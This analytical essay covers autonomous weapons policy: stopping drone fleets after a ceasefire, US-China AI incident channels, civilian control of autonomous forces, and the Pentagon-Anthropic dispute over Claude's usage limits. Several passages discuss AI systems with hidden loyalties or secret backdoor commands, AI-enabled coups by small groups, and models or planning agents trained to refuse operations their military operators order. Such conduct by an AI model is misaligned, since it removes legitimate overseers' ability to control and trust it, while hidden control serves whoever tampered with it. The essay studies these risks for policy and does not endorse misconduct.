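Nuclear targets are harder to put off limits. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and a drone's camera cannot reveal which. A government could forbid attacks on every DF-26 launcher, but this would also protect launchers firing conventional missiles at its own bases. If it instead stored a list of forbidden sites in every weapon, an enemy who captured a weapon might learn which sites the government had found.

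RAND's game suggests that leaders should also decide when to increase the autonomy of a whole force or raise the cap on its responses. A theatre commander might see either change as a technical precaution, while the enemy sees it as preparation for an attack.

### Getting every weapon to stop

If 99.9 per cent of 10,000 systems receive a stop order, the other ten will keep fighting. At the earlier rate of one possible target per vehicle every two hours, those ten would find 60 possible targets in the next 12 hours. If each system has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of receiving the order, the chance that all 10,000 receive it is about one in 22,000. For a 90 per cent chance of reaching every system, each system's chance of missing the order would have to be about one in 95,000.

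Repeating the order may not reach all ten systems, though it probably would if failures were independent. A system that missed the first message because it was behind a mountain may miss the second for the same reason. The force therefore needs more than one way to send the order and, as a last resort, authority that expires.

The order must also be hard to fake, since an enemy who could forge it could disarm the whole force. But stricter checks make a weapon more likely to reject a real order. People can make the same mistake. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant in the Philippines, dismissed leaflets about the end of the Second World War as enemy tricks and kept fighting until 1974, when his former commander travelled there to relieve him of duty. A state could let any of several senior officers stop the force but require two of them to restart it. This would make a mistaken stop easier to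 order than a mistaken attack, though a mistaken stop could still be disastrous during an invasion.

The ceasefire agreement should also define exactly what "stop" means, specifying what each type of system will do and which routes it will take. Drones that hold fire but stay in the air still look threatening. If they land where they are, the enemy may capture their technology. If they all fly home at once, the other side may mistake the movement for a new attack.

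Headquarters then has to confirm that the weapons have stopped. Suppose 500 systems do not reply. Perhaps the enemy had already destroyed 480 of them, ten received the order but have broken transmitters, and ten are still fighting. Headquarters cannot tell from their silence which are which. Records of each system's last position and remaining fuel can shorten the list, and after a few hours no small drone will still be flying. But ground robots or underwater weapons that lie in wait could remain dangerous for weeks, much as mines do.

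The enemy also needs proof that the weapons have stopped, because it cannot inspect their software and a drone that has stopped looks the same from a distance as one waiting to attack. Neutral observers could watch launchers and count drones in storage, or each system could switch on a beacon when it receives the order to stop. The owner could also share the last known positions of missing systems, although this might reveal how its forces operate.

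Without such proof, a few stragglers could restart the war. If ten of them attack while the other side's automatic response is still on, that side will send twelve drones in return, and the spiral from the model will begin again. Both sides should therefore suspend automatic retaliation before the ceasefire takes effect. They could agree that for the first day a person must investigate any small attack before anyone responds. This agreement must be strictly limited, because otherwise a government could launch ten deliberate attacks a day and call them faults.

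The law offers little guidance on weapons that keep attacking after a ceasefire because they missed the order to stop. The Hague Regulations of 1907 allow a party to end an armistice after a serious violation by the other party, and in urgent cases to resume fighting at once. If private individuals broke the armistice on their own initiative, the injured party may only demand punishment or compensation. Neither rule fits well when a drone belongs to a state but the state did not want it to attack. A ceasefire agreement could address such cases by requiring the owner to report missing weapons immediately and help the other side destroy them.

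### Agreements between rivals

Governments could agree on some of these procedures before a war. NSCAI, an American commission on AI and national security, acknowledged concerns that autonomous weapons might make escalation more likely. But according to the Arms Control Association, only four of the 756 pages in the commission's report set out steps to reduce the danger.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an autonomous incidents agreement in *AI and International Stability* (2021). They modeled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed after years of collisions and dangerous encounters between their warships. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, adopted common signals and met every year to discuss complaints. A version for autonomous systems could set minimum distances and require each side to give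 notice of large exercises and report weapons it had lost control of.

The main advantage is that each side could check the other's behaviour without seeing its code. This matters because, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out, no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that cause catastrophic escalation. But a software update could change the behaviour of an entire fleet after years of good conduct. An enemy could also exploit the known distances by sending its drones just close enough to force the other side's back. The agreement would be most useful in peacetime and in a crisis, since neither side would keep its distance in a war.

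Marking a vehicle would tell other forces that it has no crew or is operating autonomously. A captain who knew this might treat a dangerous manoeuvre as a fault instead of a threat. Marks would be practical on ships and large aircraft in peacetime, though a state might leave them off the vehicles it used for spying. In war, states would remove the marks because they would help the enemy find its targets.

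Hotlines let leaders explain an incident, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Even when the other side answers, leaders may speak too late. With the model's one-minute cycles, attacks would already be 15 times as large as the first after 15 minutes. A hotline therefore works best with caps that slow the exchange until leaders can speak.

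The United States and China announced a new channel on 25 and 26 September 2026, after a summit in Washington. The White House said it was for "SI incidents", from the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government referred to AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

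The planned US-China channel for AI incidents may have little to do with weapons. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign websites or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said each government would first need its own system for companies to report incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

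Trump and Xi went somewhat further, by the American account, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

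Bessent's wording would probably rule out an AI system that started a war by itself. It would not clearly prevent the spiral in the model, which begins with an attack by ten drones, too small to be called a major operation, and then grows by a fifth at each step. It also would not clearly prevent a person from launching 10,000 weapons and leaving every later response to software. To cover these cases, the two governments would have to agree how large an automated response may become before a person must approve it, and how each would show the other that its weapons had stopped.

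## Civilian control of a force that needs few people

A rule requiring human involvement in every major operation does not specify who must be involved, so a president could use the force against his own parliament and still comply. Civilian control means that elected leaders direct the armed forces within the law. It has always depended partly on how many people must cooperate before an order takes effect.

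### The argument from obedience

David Hume observed in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that a tyrant can rule his subjects against their will but has to win over the soldiers who enforce his rule. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers did not mutiny but obeyed slowly and held back from using force, which gave legislators time to get inside and vote to end martial law within three hours. A leader who expects such reluctance may also decide not to give the order at all.

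*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this restraint. Its first premise is that rulers will need fewer people. Today even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern. If machines can do this work, a ruler no longer has to persuade as many people to take part.

The second premise is that leaders could have the machines built to obey them personally. American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution, but a drone accepts commands from anyone with the right codes. If its designers give the president's codes priority over all others, no general can countermand the president's orders.

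Third, a system could have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the state while advancing the interests of whoever had tampered with it. One compromised program could affect every weapon that ran it, as a shared fault would.

The fourth premise is exclusive access to superhuman AI. Davidson and colleagues expect that senior officials in a government or an AI company could keep its abilities in weapons development, planning, persuasion and cyberattack to themselves, and use them to gain enough power to stage a coup. They conclude that a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy.

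The paper concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts, so only part of it applies to a force of simple drones. Such a force already needs fewer people and obeys whoever holds its command codes. A drone that attacks fuel tankers is too simple to pursue a hidden agenda, but its software could contain a secret command that gives someone else control. Exclusive access to advanced AI matters least here, because surrounding a parliament doesn't require superhuman planning.

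### One unlawful order and two brigades

Suppose a president who has lost an election orders the army to stop the new parliament from meeting. He sends the order first to a brigade of 4,000 soldiers and then to the autonomous brigade of 10,000 vehicles described earlier.

| Step | Who could refuse in the crewed brigade | Who could refuse in the autonomous brigade |
|---|---|---|
| The order leaves the president's office | The defence minister and the army chief | The same two people, unless the president's codes work without them |
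| Headquarters makes a plan | The commander, planners and lawyers | The commander and a smaller staff, because AI agents draft the plan |
| Units receive their tasks | Dozens of junior officers | 100 supervisors, or a few people if one account can direct every group |
| Vehicles leave the base | Drivers, mechanics and guards | Technicians and guards |
| Legislators approach the building | Every soldier who has to block or shoot them | The reviewers who approve attacks, unless someone has switched approval off |

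The operation is much more likely to go ahead if only a few people could stop it by refusing. If each person has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, a group of 20 will all obey about 12 per cent of the time, and a group of three about 73 per cent of the time. In reality the chances are not independent, because one refusal encourages others. The president can also choose whom to appoint, and three loyal people are much easier to find than 20.

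However, an autonomous brigade can still depend on many people. If the 238 reviewers in the earlier example must approve each attack, the president needs their cooperation. Human approval therefore protects a country's own politics as well as civilians in a war zone, a benefit that staffing cost calculations omit. The danger is greatest if one official can switch the whole force to automatic attack.

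The autonomous brigade would also do some tasks badly. Armed drones can threaten anyone who approaches a building, but they cannot easily arrest 300 legislators without hurting them, so a president who wanted them detained would still need police officers or soldiers.

### Objections

A large autonomous force still depends on many people for maintenance, supply and data, including hundreds or thousands of maintenance workers in the earlier example. Their power to stop a coup depends on how long the force can operate without them. Crews who stopped changing the batteries of small drones like those at the OFFSET exercises would ground them within the hour. A ground robot parked outside a parliament might keep working for days, while South Korea's legislators voted to end martial law less than three hours after it was declared. Engineers who refused to update maps or recognition software would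 affect the force only after weeks. Technicians may also not know they are helping a coup, since they would charge the same batteries for an exercise.

The objection is stronger after the first few days, because a new regime has to collect taxes, supply cities and repair its weapons for years. To do that without willing workers, it would need AI that could replace much of the civilian workforce, which goes far beyond an autonomous army.

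Another objection is that human soldiers are a poor safeguard because they often obey. In Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), 26 of 40 participants gave a stranger what they believed were 450-volt shocks because an experimenter told them to continue. Refusal also does not restrain a leader who can quickly find someone else to carry out the order. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him, the troops went anyway, and the army killed at least several hundred people.

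Soldiers also stage coups. An army with fewer soldiers has fewer officers who could attempt one, so autonomous weapons might make it harder for the army to overthrow an elected government but easier for a president to seize power. Which danger matters more depends on the country, and a state with a history of military coup attempts might reasonably fear its officers more than its president.

Designers could also build machines to refuse unlawful orders. A soldier might give in to a charismatic leader or to fear for his career, but neither would affect a weapon that cannot attack within 5 km of the parliament. However, software can check a distance much more easily than whether an order is lawful. In a disputed election, both candidates would claim to be the legitimate commander, and a drone cannot determine which of them the courts have recognised.

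AI agents that draft plans in a headquarters could apply a broader test, such as refusing to plan any operation against legislators. But they might also refuse a lawful plan to rescue legislators from terrorists, and a dishonest officer could get around the test by describing the blockade as an exercise. Machine refusal could still be more dependable than human refusal in clear cases that the designers foresaw, but its value depends on who can change the rules.

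### Safeguards at home

A legislature could require split authorisation, under which autonomous weapons cannot attack anything on home territory until several people have entered codes. The choice of people matters more than their number. Two American officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, which guards against a rogue officer but not against the president, who can order a launch alone. Split authorisation can restrain a president only if at least one code belongs to someone the president cannot dismiss, such as an opposition leader or a judge.

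The arrangement could delay or block a country's defence if an invader struck while the judge was asleep, or if the opposition withheld its code for partisan reasons. To reduce this risk, a state could exempt defences against incoming missiles and drones, and let one approval cover a whole invaded region. Courts might strike down the requirement in a country whose constitution gives command to the president alone. Legislators there could instead try to fund only weapons that have the lock.

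A software lock does little to restrain someone who can remove it with an update. Officers should therefore control the launching of weapons, while separate engineers control changes to the software. The American plan keeps the portfolio manager for unmanned systems out of operations, but the manager and the combatant commanders ultimately answer to the same defense secretary and president.

Logs help most if someone outside the chain of command sees them at once. A log read a year later can help prosecute a commander, but not after a successful coup, when the plotters would control the prosecutors. If every change to the limits on using the weapons on home territory sent an immediate alert to legislators and independent inspectors, they could raise the alarm while officers were still deciding whether to obey. Operations abroad would stay secret because the alerts would cover only home territory.

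Independent testers would struggle to find a hidden command. If it is a six-digit code, trying 10,000 of the million possibilities gives a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Testers therefore also need to examine the source code, the training data and the record of who changed them. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, and want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Dividing the force among five suppliers would limit how many vehicles one hidden command could control, but even a fifth of the 10,000 vehicles could be enough to seize a capital.

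### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Suppliers can refuse before anyone gives an order, by limiting how the military may use their products. The American AI company Anthropic tried this with Claude, a language model that US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

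On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

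The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how the military fights. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, adds that commanders cannot be sure what an essential AI system will do in an operation if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a serious concern for any army that builds its plans around one model.

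Anthropic replied that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors, but argues that the government used a law against sabotage to punish the company for its public statements and its position in negotiations.

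Two federal courts reached different results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing. The law in her case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description. She cancelled the designation made under that law and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with the company.

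The appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in this case covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that a company manipulates a model by training it not to perform certain tasks. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

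On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

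Both rulings stand until the full court acts. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but it may not bar them from all other business with Anthropic. The government has also appealed against an earlier injunction in the California case, and that appeal was still open in October, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

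The Pentagon has not softened its position. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, complained in a 20 November interview that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). That list is much broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account of the negotiations.

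### Could a supplier stop an unlawful order?

Anthropic's terms would have done little to stop the president in the thought experiment. The California court found that the limits were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Blockading a parliament is not a lawful use, so it would also break the clause that the Pentagon wanted. The two sides disagreed about uses that may be lawful but that Anthropic considered unsafe. Neither version of the contract gave anyone the power to halt an operation.

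A refusal trained into the model would be a stronger check, because the president's staff could not simply ignore it. But because of the Washington ruling, a company that trains a model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considers authorised could lose its defence business, even if it is open about the training. The risk should be smaller if Congress requires the refusal by law or the Pentagon asks for it. One company's refusal also achieves little while its competitors are willing to sell without conditions.

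A supplier able to stop an army from operating would also be a danger. Davidson and colleagues count the leaders of AI companies, along with heads of state and military officials, among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses the possibility that a private group could build its own AI-controlled armed force. An executive who could disable a country's drones during a crisis would have power over its elected government, whatever his intentions.

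Limits set by a legislature would be more legitimate than a company's terms, and they could bind every supplier and the president. Legislators would first have to define what they were limiting, and Just Security argues that democratic oversight cannot work while the people involved use the same words for different things. For example, a law against using "fully autonomous weapons" domestically might not cover a drone such as the Altius until a commander stopped requiring operators to approve each target.
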